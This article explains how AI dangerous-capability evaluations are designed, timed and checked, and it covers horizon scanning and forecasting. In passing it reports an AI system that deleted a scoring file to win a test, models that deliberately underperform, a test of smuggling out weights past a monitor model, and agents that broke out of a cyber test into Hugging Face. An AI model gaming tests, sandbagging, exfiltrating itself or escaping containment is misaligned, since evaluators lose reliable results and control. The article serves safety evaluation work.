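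They then cut the sensitivity of both sets to 0.1 above level 6, to simulate evaluators running out of money for harder tests. The better set still missed the crossing only about 10% of the time, but the weaker set now missed it 40% of the time. When they also moved the threshold into this poorly tested range, both sets missed the crossing more than 80% of the time, and good tests at lower levels did not help.

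### Dividing money between easy and hard tests

The opposite plan, with nearly all the testing above level 6, also did badly. The estimate fell far behind the models' true level before they reached the threshold, and detection took about one period longer than with even coverage. An evaluator who follows this plan sees few signs of progress and may cut the testing budget just as models approach the threshold. Governments and developers also lose time to prepare. If the threshold is too high, models may cause harm at lower levels that nobody is testing.

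Evaluators who spend their whole budget on tests near the current frontier have a different problem, because they have to guess how capable the next models will be. They base that guess on past estimates that were already too low, so the errors build up. If progress suddenly accelerates, models can then move beyond the range of all the tests. Bova and colleagues therefore advise evaluators with a fixed budget to fund tests near the frontier and tests for more severe dangers at the same time.

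In an example with invented numbers, existing tests have placed today's models at 4 on the scale, and the threshold is at 6. The evaluator must trade sensitivity against range, with enough resources for either a sensitivity of 2 across two units of the scale or a sensitivity of 1 across four.

| Plan | Chance of seeing any progress in a model at 5.5 | Chance of noticing that a model at 7 has crossed |
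|---|---|---|
| Everything between 4 and 6 | 95% | 0% |
| Everything between 6 and 8 | 0% | 86% |
| Spread evenly from 4 to 8 | 78% | 63% |

The even spread gives up some accuracy at each level but avoids both zeros. The table assumes that hard tests cost the same as easy ones, as Bova and colleagues do for simplicity. If tests above the threshold cost twice as much and the evaluator divided the money equally, the chance of noticing the model at 7 would fall to 39%. That might justify spending more than half the budget on hard tests, especially if missing a crossing would be far worse than misjudging the trend.

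Starting late makes evaluation harder because the evaluator has less time to reach the same sensitivity and less information about where on the difficulty scale to concentrate it. Bova and colleagues also simulated a programme that starts with generous funding and loses it as competition between developers intensifies. The early tests stay accurate for a while, so the estimate of dangerous capability looks trustworthy, but it suddenly becomes much too low once models move beyond those tests.

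### What the model leaves out

The advice to mix easy and hard tests seems sound, but Bova and colleagues chose their percentages for illustration, so evaluators shouldn't take them literally. They looked at real evaluations of scheming and software work, and concluded that it was still too difficult to work out a test's sensitivity from published results.

A single scale of danger is also a large simplification, because a model can be excellent at finding software flaws but poor at planning laboratory work. An evaluator could use a separate scale for each threat, but would then miss dangers that come from a combination of abilities, such as long-term planning and deception. Bova and colleagues consider such combinations the greatest risk but leave them to future work.

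The assumption of no false positives is easier to check, and it is wrong. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task that awarded points for output that matched the contents of a certain file. The AI system deleted the file, output nothing and received a nearly perfect score. Such errors matter especially here because the estimate is the highest level detected, so one false pass on a hard test can determine it. If an evaluator ran 50 tests above a model's true level and each had a 2% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass would be 64%. Evaluators should read the logs of any surprising success before they raise their estimate.

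The formula also assumes that each test's chance of missing a crossing is independent of the others. In practice, tests often miss for a shared reason, such as poor prompting or a model that deliberately does badly. If there is a 20% chance that a model holds back on every test, the chance of noticing a crossing falls from 63% to 51%, and adding more tests of the same kind cannot raise it above 80%. The money would be better spent on improving elicitation than on more tests.

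### Limit tests

Karnofsky uses the term "limit eval", or limit test, for the hardest test that somebody could run within a year or so and use for important decisions. It comes as close as possible to the harmful task without causing the harm.

In the limit test for basic biological weapons, determined novices would get a laboratory, an AI model and a harmless substitute for the dangerous agent, and evaluators would check whether they finish the work. The novice laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came fairly close to this. For advanced weapons, the participants would resemble the staff of a second-tier state programme and would attempt safe tasks that normally require top experts. Karnofsky mentions a precedent, the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

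Cyber security tests can be closer to reality. Experts like those a moderately resourced state employs could use a model to attack organisations that had agreed to it, taking no sensitive data and reporting how they got in. If a model's main strength is finding software flaws, evaluators could give it to professional researchers and measure whether they find and exploit flaws much faster than before.

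A model that passes a limit test might still be unable to cause the harm, because controlled conditions are easier than real ones. But evaluators would have no harder practical test that could show this. Karnofsky therefore thinks that when a model passes, developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability, and add safeguards.

Few evaluators will run limit tests often, but a written design for one is still useful. Naming the participants, the task and the time allowed makes a vague threshold specific. Designers of cheaper tests can also use the design to look for tasks that a model would have to manage before it could pass the limit test.

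### Letting an easy test stand in for a hard one

A precursor capability is an easier ability that evaluators expect a model to show before the dangerous one. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) treats precursors as "but for" skills, without which the model couldn't perform the dangerous action. If a model lacks one, evaluators can conclude that it also lacks the dangerous capability without running the limit test.

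Anthropic used this reasoning in its May 2025 policy, which a later version has replaced. To rule out a model's ability to automate AI research, the company considered it enough to show that the model couldn't do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take people two to eight hours. Once a model could do them, Anthropic would start testing for the full threshold.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, sets two conditions for a task of this kind. It must be very likely that an AI that can't do the task also lacks the dangerous capability, and the model must fail the task "robustly". To show robust failure, testers have to make a serious effort to get the model to succeed, including further training, the best available tools and, where useful, several copies working together. Showing convincingly that a model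 fails an easy task can therefore take much more work than an ordinary run of the test.

The strength of the inference depends on how often safe models would pass. In an invented example, a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability. Models with the capability pass an easier test 95% of the time, and models without it pass 30% of the time. If the model fails, the probability that it has the capability drops from 10% to 0.8%, which may be low enough to skip the limit test. If it passes, the probability rises to 26%, so the evaluator needs a harder test.

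Failing a test of a precursor skill doesn't show that a model lacks the dangerous capability if the model can do without that skill. For example, an engineer who already knows how to move through a company's network may need a model only to find one software flaw, so the model's poor performance at planning a whole attack offers little reassurance. A test built around human skills can mislead in the same way, because a model may reach the dangerous result by a method that people wouldn't use.

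A precursor can also appear too close to the dangerous capability to give warning. If the easier ability appears in March and the dangerous one in April, developers who test in January and again in June will find neither the first time and both the second. Developers need months to prepare strong safeguards, so a precursor is most useful when models usually show it at least that long before the dangerous capability.

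### Testing in stages

The UK's AI Security Institute combines easy and hard tests in its cyber work. It begins with automated tests that run quickly on a model before release and give a general picture of its abilities. By about 2025 it had built more than 80 of these, rising in difficulty to roughly the level of a professional.

Automated tests often underestimate what a model can do at its best, so specialists then probe it directly. Teams with both cyber and AI expertise give the model open-ended problems and measure the least human help it needs to finish a task. The AI Security Institute finds that this better represents what a sophisticated attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly combines automated tests, which can keep up with frequent releases, with occasional deeper studies to check that those tests still measure the right thing.

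The AI Security Institute decides which easier abilities to test by breaking a dangerous capability into sub-capabilities. It draws them as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows link each ability to the abilities that depend on it and never form a loop. The institute used this method to produce 50 tasks for testing whether a model can copy itself across the internet. One task requires the model to smuggle out the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make it work) while doing a legitimate job and avoiding detection by another language model.

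A breakdown like this shows where progress is happening, even while the score on a complete replication task stays at zero. If a model can acquire computing power and install software but always fails to copy its weights, evaluators know to check that ability first next time. They still need to test the complete task, because a model that passes every part separately may lose track of a long plan or fail to recover from a mistake.

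### When models outgrow a screening test

A screening test takes few resources to run, and its main use is to show that a model is still far from a threshold. It can no longer show this once models without the dangerous capability also pass. In the earlier example, suppose models have improved so much that those without the capability pass 95% of the time, as often as those with it. If the evaluator initially puts the probability that a model has the capability at 10%, it stays at 10% whether the model passes or fails.

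This had happened to several tests by 2026, including Anthropic's test of influence campaigns and the two long virology tasks on which Mythos 5.1 scored above the company's mark. For novel weapons, Anthropic relied heavily on work with people instead, such as the specialists' ratings and the 16-hour planning exercise. For influence campaigns, it reported no conclusive result from a harder test.

In cyber security, the UK institute followed its earlier practice networks with the harder Zero Energy, which is already too easy for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Gekker and colleagues advise designers to estimate how long a test will stay useful before they start building it. If a test takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, and becomes too easy eight months after work begins, it will be useful for three months. Setting its difficulty to suit today's models would shorten that further.

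A test that scores intermediate steps usually stays useful longer than one marked only pass or fail. It measures progress before a model can finish the task, and it shows which steps still stop a model that is close to finishing. Once the strongest models get near-perfect scores, those scores are useful mainly as a check that the testing equipment works, but evaluators can keep the test for small or specialised models, which may still fail it.

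For automated AI research, developers can partly replace tests with records of their own work. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 no longer includes the checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks, although the company says earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. The policy relies instead on the two signs Anthropic considered for Mythos 5.1: whether the model could replace the company's researchers (at no more than five times the cost) and whether automation had doubled the speed of AI progress. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company use evidence of its own research progress. Google argues that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does, whereas attackers might try much harder than its testers to misuse a model.

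Unlike a fixed set of tasks, these records can't saturate. But they show an acceleration only after it has begun, which is why OpenAI calls its own similar measure a "lagging indicator". Progress can also speed up because a company hired more people or bought more computers. Outside evaluators can't see most of the records, so harder tests remain important for them.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of a model, with the tools available at the time. Developers have used three main triggers for retesting: more training compute, the passage of time, and a visible jump in general ability.

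Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would run a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one it had fully assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. METR's template has almost the same rule for models that have reached the frontier.

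In a later example, Anthropic imagines computing power and the efficiency of training methods each tripling in a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and reach the fourfold trigger after 3.8 months. The time limit therefore comes first when progress is slow, and the compute trigger comes first when it is fast.

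Neither a compute trigger nor a fixed testing interval works well alone. Better tools can greatly improve a model's capabilities without further training, as they did with GPT-4 Turbo's ability to exploit software flaws, and a compute trigger would miss that. Testing at fixed intervals would catch it eventually, but possibly months too late when developers release models frequently, and it wastes money when nothing has changed. A fourfold increase in compute is also an arbitrary trigger, because a model just below a threshold could cross it after a much smaller increase.

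Under its current rule, from April 2026, Google decides when to run a full assessment mostly by judging whether a model's abilities have changed. It runs one before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, with a possible exception for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it looks at features such as size and general benchmark scores after each round of post-training (training that follows the initial training). It may also run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has materially improved and the improvement could undermine the earlier argument that the risk was acceptable.

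Google's rule avoids repeating expensive tests after trivial updates, but it gives no figure for what counts as a material improvement, so outsiders can't check whether Google followed it. General benchmarks can also hide a large change in one field. If an index averages ten subjects, and a model gains 30 points in virology and 1 point in each of the others, the index rises by only 3.9. Extra training on biological data should therefore lead to new biological tests, whatever the index shows. Under METR's template, a model with special training on chemical or biological data doesn't qualify for lighter testing.

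Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. How far below depends on how often it tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models gain 3 points a month on a test and full assessments are six months apart. The alert threshold must then be at least 18 points below the critical level. If progress doubles in speed, the evaluator must either lower the threshold to 36 points below the critical level or test every three months, and Google allows for both adjustments.

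Under the rule it has used since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. The rule has no compute multiple. Its deadlines apply to published analyses, so Anthropic has more freedom than before over when to run particular tests.

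OpenAI's 2025 framework ties tests of its tracked capabilities to major releases. Its newer governance framework allows OpenAI to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development and after release. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company will review the published safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months to decide whether they need updating. The company must revise a report if post-training changes the model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk.

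Tests triggered by a model's release come too late for dangers that arise while a developer is training the model or using it internally. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how, in August 2026, the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale. A smaller run can reveal a problem before the company creates the more dangerous model, although some abilities may appear only at full scale.

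An outside evaluator usually doesn't know how much compute a developer has used or what the developer is testing internally, but it can run a cheap screening set on every major release. It can then repeat the expensive tests when scores jump, when the developer adds powerful tools or specialised training, or when six months have passed since the last full round. If developers release much stronger models every two months, six months is too long, and the evaluator should shorten the interval before the next model arrives.

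## Horizon scanning for threats not yet on the list

An evaluator can rank and test the listed threats well and still miss one that nobody has written down. Horizon scanning is a structured search for early signs of such threats. *The Futures Toolkit* (UK Government Office for Science, 2024) describes it as systematically collecting insights on "emerging trends and weak signals of change". A weak signal might be one strange incident, or a laboratory result that few people outside the field have noticed.

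### Proposing threats without predicting them

A forecaster answers a defined question, usually with a number. Most forecasting models project past trends and assume that the system behind those trends stays the same, so the Government Office for Science considers the models less reliable over longer periods. Horizon scanners look for things that could change the system, and they don't have to say how likely each one is. For an evaluator, a candidate threat only has to be plausible enough to justify a few days' work on a threat model.

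Surveys that ask experts about known risks help rank those risks but are unlikely to identify new ones. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if present trends continue. *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper about invasive species, warns that researchers often mislabel such surveys, and that a survey of hot topics isn't in itself horizon scanning.

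### A scan step by step

The Government Office for Science divides a horizon scan into five steps. Organisers recruit scanners from different backgrounds, starting with no more than ten. The scanners pick sources they don't usually read, such as foreign newspapers and specialist journals. Each week, every scanner writes roughly a page on one development and why it might matter, so ten people produce about 60 pages in six weeks. At a workshop, the group sorts the findings by likelihood and impact. The organisers then write up perhaps four to eight of them, including some that are unlikely but would have a large impact.

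In an open workshop, confident or senior people can sway everyone else. Anonymous scoring reduces this problem. The Government Office for Science treats it as a separate tool, the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires without seeing who gave which answer. A group of conservation scientists has combined the two in an annual scan since 2009. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe the latest one:

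1. The 26 participants consulted about 700 people, and each submitted two to five issues. Of the 96 issues they submitted, 88 remained after the organisers dropped those outside the scope and merged duplicates.
2. Participants privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. They received the list in one of three orders, so that tired scorers wouldn't all neglect the same issues.
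3. Each participant researched four or five issues that somebody else had submitted, and the group then discussed 35 issues at a workshop.
4. Participants privately scored each issue again after discussing it. The 15 issues with the best median rank made the final list.

Some people give high scores to everything, so the organisers convert each person's scores to ranks before combining them. They then take the median rank for each issue, because one enthusiast or sceptic can distort the mean. If five people rank an issue 3rd, 4th, 5th, 6th and 80th, its mean rank is 19.6 but its median rank is 5.

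Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, also found that broad topics usually score higher than specific ones because they include so much, even though they are too vague to guide a decision. The organisers therefore gave participants one example written at five levels of detail and asked for issues at about the middle level. For an AI evaluator, "cyber attack" would be too broad and a flaw in one brand of router too narrow. A suitable candidate might be AI agents that take over home routers to hide the source of other attacks.

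*Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, which covered AI, national security and human performance, assigned at least two "cynics" to research each of its 12 shortlisted issues in depth before the workshop. Nobody was a cynic for their own proposal, so at least three people, including the proposer, knew each issue well before the group scored it again.

Evaluators who copy these methods should be careful with the novelty criterion. Sutherland and colleagues normally drop an issue if more than 55% of participants have already heard of it. Under that rule, any group of AI evaluators would drop biological weapons and cyber attacks. A scan can therefore find threats to add to a list, but its scores don't show whether a new threat deserves testing before an old one.

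Horizon scans are cheap. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019) puts the annual budget at £9,000, well under 1% of METR's estimate of what the novice laboratory trial cost. That budget can't cover much of the participants' time, which an evaluator might have to pay for.

### The 2020 ranking of AI crimes

In 2020, researchers at University College London (UCL) published *AI-enabled future crime*, which used a similar approach to look for crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. They collected examples from research papers, the news and fiction, then sorted them into three overlapping groups: crimes that defeat an AI system, uses of AI to prevent crime, and uses of AI to commit it.

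In February 2019, 31 people attended a two-day workshop. Fourteen were academics, seven came from companies, and ten came from public bodies such as the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. The sessions covered prediction, fake content, snooping and biometrics, and autonomous machines. Delegates worked in mixed groups of four to six, and could add crimes of their own to those the organisers had prepared. They rated each crime on four dimensions:

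- Harm: the damage to victims or society, including terror and loss of trust in public institutions.
- Profit: how far the crime would achieve the criminal's aim, which could be money, terror or the ruin of somebody's reputation.
- Achievability: how feasible the crime would be, given the technology, data and engineering it needs.
- Difficulty of defeat: how hard it would be to prevent the crime, detect it or make it unprofitable.

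Groups had to rate each dimension separately. They judged harm, for instance, as if the crime had succeeded, so that a crime didn't get a low harm rating just because it was unlikely. For each dimension, they placed the crimes on a grid whose seven columns held 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 crimes. Only one crime could get the highest rating and one the lowest, so the groups had to pick out the extremes and avoided long arguments about the middle.

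The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the scores across groups and converted the four dimensions to a common scale. They then calculated:

Severity = the lower of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

The sum of achievability and difficulty of defeat stands for how likely a crime is to succeed, and the sum of harm and profit for how bad it would be. Severity is the lower of the two sums, so a crime needs a high score on both to rank highly. Suppose, with invented scores, that crime X gets 2.0 for harm, 1.5 for profit, −1.0 for achievability and −0.5 for difficulty of defeat. Its harm and profit add up to 3.5 and its other two scores to −1.5, so its severity is −1.5. Crime Y gets 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, so both its sums and its severity are 0.9. Adding all four scores would rank X first, by 2.0 to 1.8, but the UCL rule ranks Y first because X, though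 more harmful and profitable, probably wouldn't work.

When scores are added together, a high score on one criterion can still offset a low score on another. Delegates thought the barriers that stop ordinary cars would also stop driverless vehicles used as weapons, but they rated this crime so achievable and harmful that it still came in the top group.

That group had six crimes: impersonation with fake audio or video (deepfakes), driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing (fraudulent messages that AI adapts to each recipient), disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Deepfakes ranked first overall, with high scores on all four dimensions.

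The study's published list contains 20 crimes, each described under its own heading, with 6 of high concern, 8 of medium concern and 6 of low concern. University College London's press release, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), also gives 20, as does *AI enabled future crime* (Greatrix, 2020), a blog post by a member of UCL's policy unit. The article's abstract gives 18 categories, which may be left over from an earlier way of merging similar crimes. The article also gives the number of groups as six in the text and five in a chart caption. Six is more likely, since five groups of at most six people couldn't have included all 31 delegates.

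### What the delegates got right and wrong

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some of this ranking. The AI Security Institute planned for deepfakes in its agenda from about 2025, where it expected to extend its tests of criminal misuse from text to audio, images and video, and gave impersonation in scams as an example. The evidence on phishing is less direct. Reported cybercrime losses have grown, but the records don't show how much AI contributed, let alone AI-written messages. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered information, finance and national security the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks. This fits a ranking with deepfakes and phishing near the top, but these are also expert judgements and may share the same biases.

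The ranking of driverless vehicles looks less useful. Greatrix wrote in 2020 that fully autonomous vehicles were not yet on the road. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but the use of driverless vehicles as weapons still appears hypothetical. The delegates were considering the next 15 years, so they could yet prove right.

The crimes that delegates ranked lower or left out are a bigger problem. Delegates put cyber attacks by learning systems in the middle group, partly because they weren't sure such attacks were achievable. The success of two OpenAI models against the Zero Energy network suggests that they are. None of the 20 crimes involved biological weapons, a threat that both developers and institutes include in their criteria. The workshop's themes were fake content, surveillance, prediction and machines, so delegates had little reason to propose a biological crime.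 An evaluator that used the ranking to plan its work would have started with deepfakes and built no biology tests.

### The 2018 report on malicious uses

An earlier report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), was broader in scope but did not rank anything. Its 26 authors came from 14 institutions, including OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They held a two-day workshop in Oxford and then spent months on research, according to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018). They wrote scenarios for digital, physical and political security.

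One of their predictions was that AI would ease the trade-off between the scale and effectiveness of cyber attacks. Their example, reported in the trade magazine Professional Security, was spear phishing, in which an attacker studies one victim and writes a convincing message. This takes too much labour to do to a million people, so mass attacks have generally used crude messages. The best recent evidence is on network intrusion. A hundred runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run against Zero Energy would cost about $17,000. Nobody has shown the same result against a hundred real companies, but skilled intrusion clearly needs much less human labour than it did in 2018.

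The report also forecast rapid growth in cybercrime and the misuse of drones over the next decade (University of Cambridge, 2018). Cybercrime has grown, but it probably would have without AI. Drones have spread enormously, but largely through war. Sutherland and colleagues report that Ukraine and Russia now make hundreds of thousands of drones a year that trail a fibre-optic cable, and that fighters in Mali and Myanmar use them too. The cable protects the control signal from jamming without relying on AI. The 2018 group correctly predicted that drones would become a much bigger danger, but AI wasn't the main reason.

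A third prediction was an unprecedented rise in the use of bots to manipulate elections and the news. OpenAI investigates covert influence operations that use its products, so some people are clearly trying, but this prediction is harder to check because good measurements of the effect on voters are scarce. Phrases like "rapid growth" and "unprecedented rise" also make a prediction easy to fulfil, because they don't specify what figure would count as a failure.

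The University of Cambridge also quotes a warning about AI capabilities that are "subhuman but nevertheless much more scalable than human labour". A test that compares a model only with the best human experts could miss the danger of mediocre work done very cheaply, so evaluators should also record the cost per attempt.

### How often scans are right

Conservation scientists have checked their scans more carefully. They started scanning because a policy had caught them unprepared. Sutherland and Ockendon recall that President George W. Bush announced support for biofuels in 2006, and that conservationists discussed the environmental costs only much later. Their first scan, in 2009, listed 15 topics. In 2019, *Ten Years On* traced each topic through the scientific literature and the news in the decade since that scan.

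| What happened to the topic | Number of topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

Twelve of the 15 topics had emerged to some degree, and 11 (73%) had at least moderate effects. Microplastic pollution and synthetic meat were among the successes. Sutherland and Ockendon, who organised the tenth scan, write that "almost all" the issues had grown in importance, which slightly overstates the result, since three had not emerged. The result for health is similar. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that a review found a long-running Delphi exercise accurate on 14 of 18 issues (78%).

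These figures are encouraging for a method that takes so little work. If a quarter of an evaluator's candidates never become threats, the evaluator has wasted a few days on each of those. But the figures only cover topics that the scanners listed, so neither review measures misses, which should worry an evaluator more than false alarms. If, for example, 30 important conservation issues emerged during that decade and the scan had found 11 of them, it would have missed almost two-thirds.

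A threat may also fail to appear because somebody acted on the warning. In 2016, the conservation scan listed unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 should prevent it for at least 16 years. Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can tell whether listing an issue affected what happened to it. The 2016 scan also listed artificial superintelligence, with a question about how its developers were considering the environment. In the scan ten years later, three of the 15 new issues involved AI.

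Scans in other fields can also supply candidates. The latest conservation list includes mirror life, cells built from mirror images of natural biological molecules. Such cells might evade immune systems and existing drugs, though it is uncertain whether anyone could make them. An evaluator with biologists on its staff could ask whether AI is likely to help people make them sooner, and whether any of its current tests would detect that.

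### Incidents as a source of candidates

Evaluators can also start from things that have already gone wrong. An observed misuse, accident or near miss is good evidence of what is possible, which workshop delegates can only guess. The AI Security Institute expects its list of risks to change as government, national security bodies and the wider public report on which emerging risks are severe and common. For example, it was exploring ways to combat AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It also planned to study usage data with developers and the police to learn what criminals ask models to do.

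An incident in July 2026 appears to have changed what OpenAI tests. OpenAI agents taking a cyber security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, but the break-in raised the separate question of whether the agents would stay inside the test. In September, while rewriting its safety rules after the breach, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because one had gained limited internet access. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was continually testing its containment with its strongest models.

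To identify a candidate threat from an incident, an evaluator has to work out which step the AI made possible. Suppose a clerk pays a false invoice after a call in her manager's cloned voice. Voice cloning is already a familiar threat. But if the evaluator learns from the records that a model also chose the clerk, found out when the manager would be on a plane and timed the call, the new candidate is automated selection of victims. The evaluator can then check whether any existing test covers it.

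Incident reports are incomplete because people mostly find misuse where somebody is looking for it. They also come too late for the worst threats. Evaluators can foresee a large fraud from thousands of small ones, but they will have no such incidents to warn them of an AI-assisted pandemic. Incident reports are therefore useful for identifying frequent harms, but a workshop with well-briefed people who expect misuse is better for rare ones.

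### Objections to scanning

Critics object that nobody can score a list of possibilities, because scanners who say only that a threat might appear are never wrong. Scans are also hard to compare because, according to *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, there is no standard guidance on reporting how scanners find, select and rank items. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) says that scans are meant to improve preparedness, not accuracy. That fairly describes their purpose, but it could excuse any list, however poor. A better response to the critics is to give each candidate threat an observable sign and a date, such as police in two countries reporting a certain kind of attack by the end of 2027. Forecasters can then estimate its probability, and anyone can check the result.

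Some critics also worry that anonymous scoring can produce a precise ranking that creates unjustified confidence in what are still opinions. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* responds that structured group methods have outperformed unstructured judgement and other ways of forecasting, including prediction markets. This is a good reason to use structured methods when data are lacking, but it doesn't make small differences in rank meaningful.

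Scans may also favour vivid threats. The UCL organisers acknowledged that current events had partly shaped their rankings. The delegates met after several years of vehicle attacks in cities such as Nice, Berlin and London, and they put driverless vehicles in the top group. During the workshop, a news story broke about a text generator that its makers thought might be too dangerous to release, which strengthened the case that AI-written fake news was achievable. The UCL groups agreed their ratings together, so private scoring would have helped. Including cynics would have helped too, but neither measure does much when all the participants have read the same news. Organisers can do more by inviting people with different backgrounds, such as a fraud investigator, a hospital engineer and somebody from another continent.

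The objection that lists only grow is harder to answer. If each of the 17 conservation scans had produced 15 issues, the total would now be 255, and spending three days on each issue would take one person more than three years. AI could lengthen lists further by making candidates easier to write. Two of the issues submitted for the 2026 conservation scan turned out to be written by generative AI, although neither reached the final 15.

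Scanners can limit this growth by agreeing on rules for removing items. For a related exercise, the Government Office for Science advises teams to "track" trends that are uncertain and less important for now, and to "park" less important trends that are fairly certain. An evaluator could go further and keep only ten candidates, so that a new one has to replace an old one. Each candidate could also expire after a year unless somebody has written a threat model for it or found a new incident. An expired candidate may come back, so the team should record why it was dropped and what evidence would make them reconsider.

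## Forecasts of test results, checked against outcomes

An evaluator who starts building a test today has to guess what models will be able to do by the time the test is ready. Since 2021, forecasters have published many such guesses with dates and numbers that anyone can check. They have often underestimated test scores, but in the one large laboratory trial they greatly overestimated how much AI would help in practice.

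### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group asked professional forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. Each question carried a $5,000 prize pool, spread over this deadline and three later ones. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
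| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to nearly double, but it rose sevenfold, to 50.3%. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' ranges. The size of the MATH error was partly luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due, and the error would have been smaller if the contest had ended a day earlier.

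The contest's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain some of the error. But Steinhardt had paid a well-regarded group called Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave roughly a one in four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026, and a model reached that score four years early. Specialists probably wouldn't have done better, since Steinhardt recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that he and the experts he talked to had underestimated progress too.

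One commenter thought the forecasters should have given more weight to high scores, because researchers had tried so few systems on MATH, and suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks changed soon after release. On one language test, for example, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Evaluators should therefore be wary of assuming that a new test will stay hard because every model fails it now.

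Evidence is mixed on whether forecasters expect AI to progress too quickly or too slowly. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress to be faster than it was. A 2022 tournament had 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts on many topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress.

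### The survey for the end of 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most had heard of it through social media or a newsletter. They were fairly junior, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were more bullish about AI than most people. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts with the results:

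| Benchmark | Best score given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cyber security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

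These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. The biggest miss was on Cybench, the benchmark most relevant to dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI suspects, based on the reasons a few dozen forecasters gave, that some hadn't extended the existing trend and that others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

An outdated starting point probably also contributed to the error. The survey gave the best Cybench score as 35%, but AI Digest (2025) later found that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45%. Forecasters expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have put their forecast at 72% and halved the error. Evaluators should therefore check the current best score before asking for forecasts.

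The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, largely because of when people answered. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and reported a score of 24%, which was already higher than the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Forecasts made a few weeks before the announcement were far too low, but about two-thirds of the forecasters answered after it, and their higher forecasts brought the overall median close to the eventual result.

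### What a higher risk rating shows

The survey also covered OpenAI's risk ratings, which ran from low to critical under its 2023 framework. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cyber security rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the model autonomy rating would too, and 30% that the CBRN weapons rating would rise from medium to high. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened.

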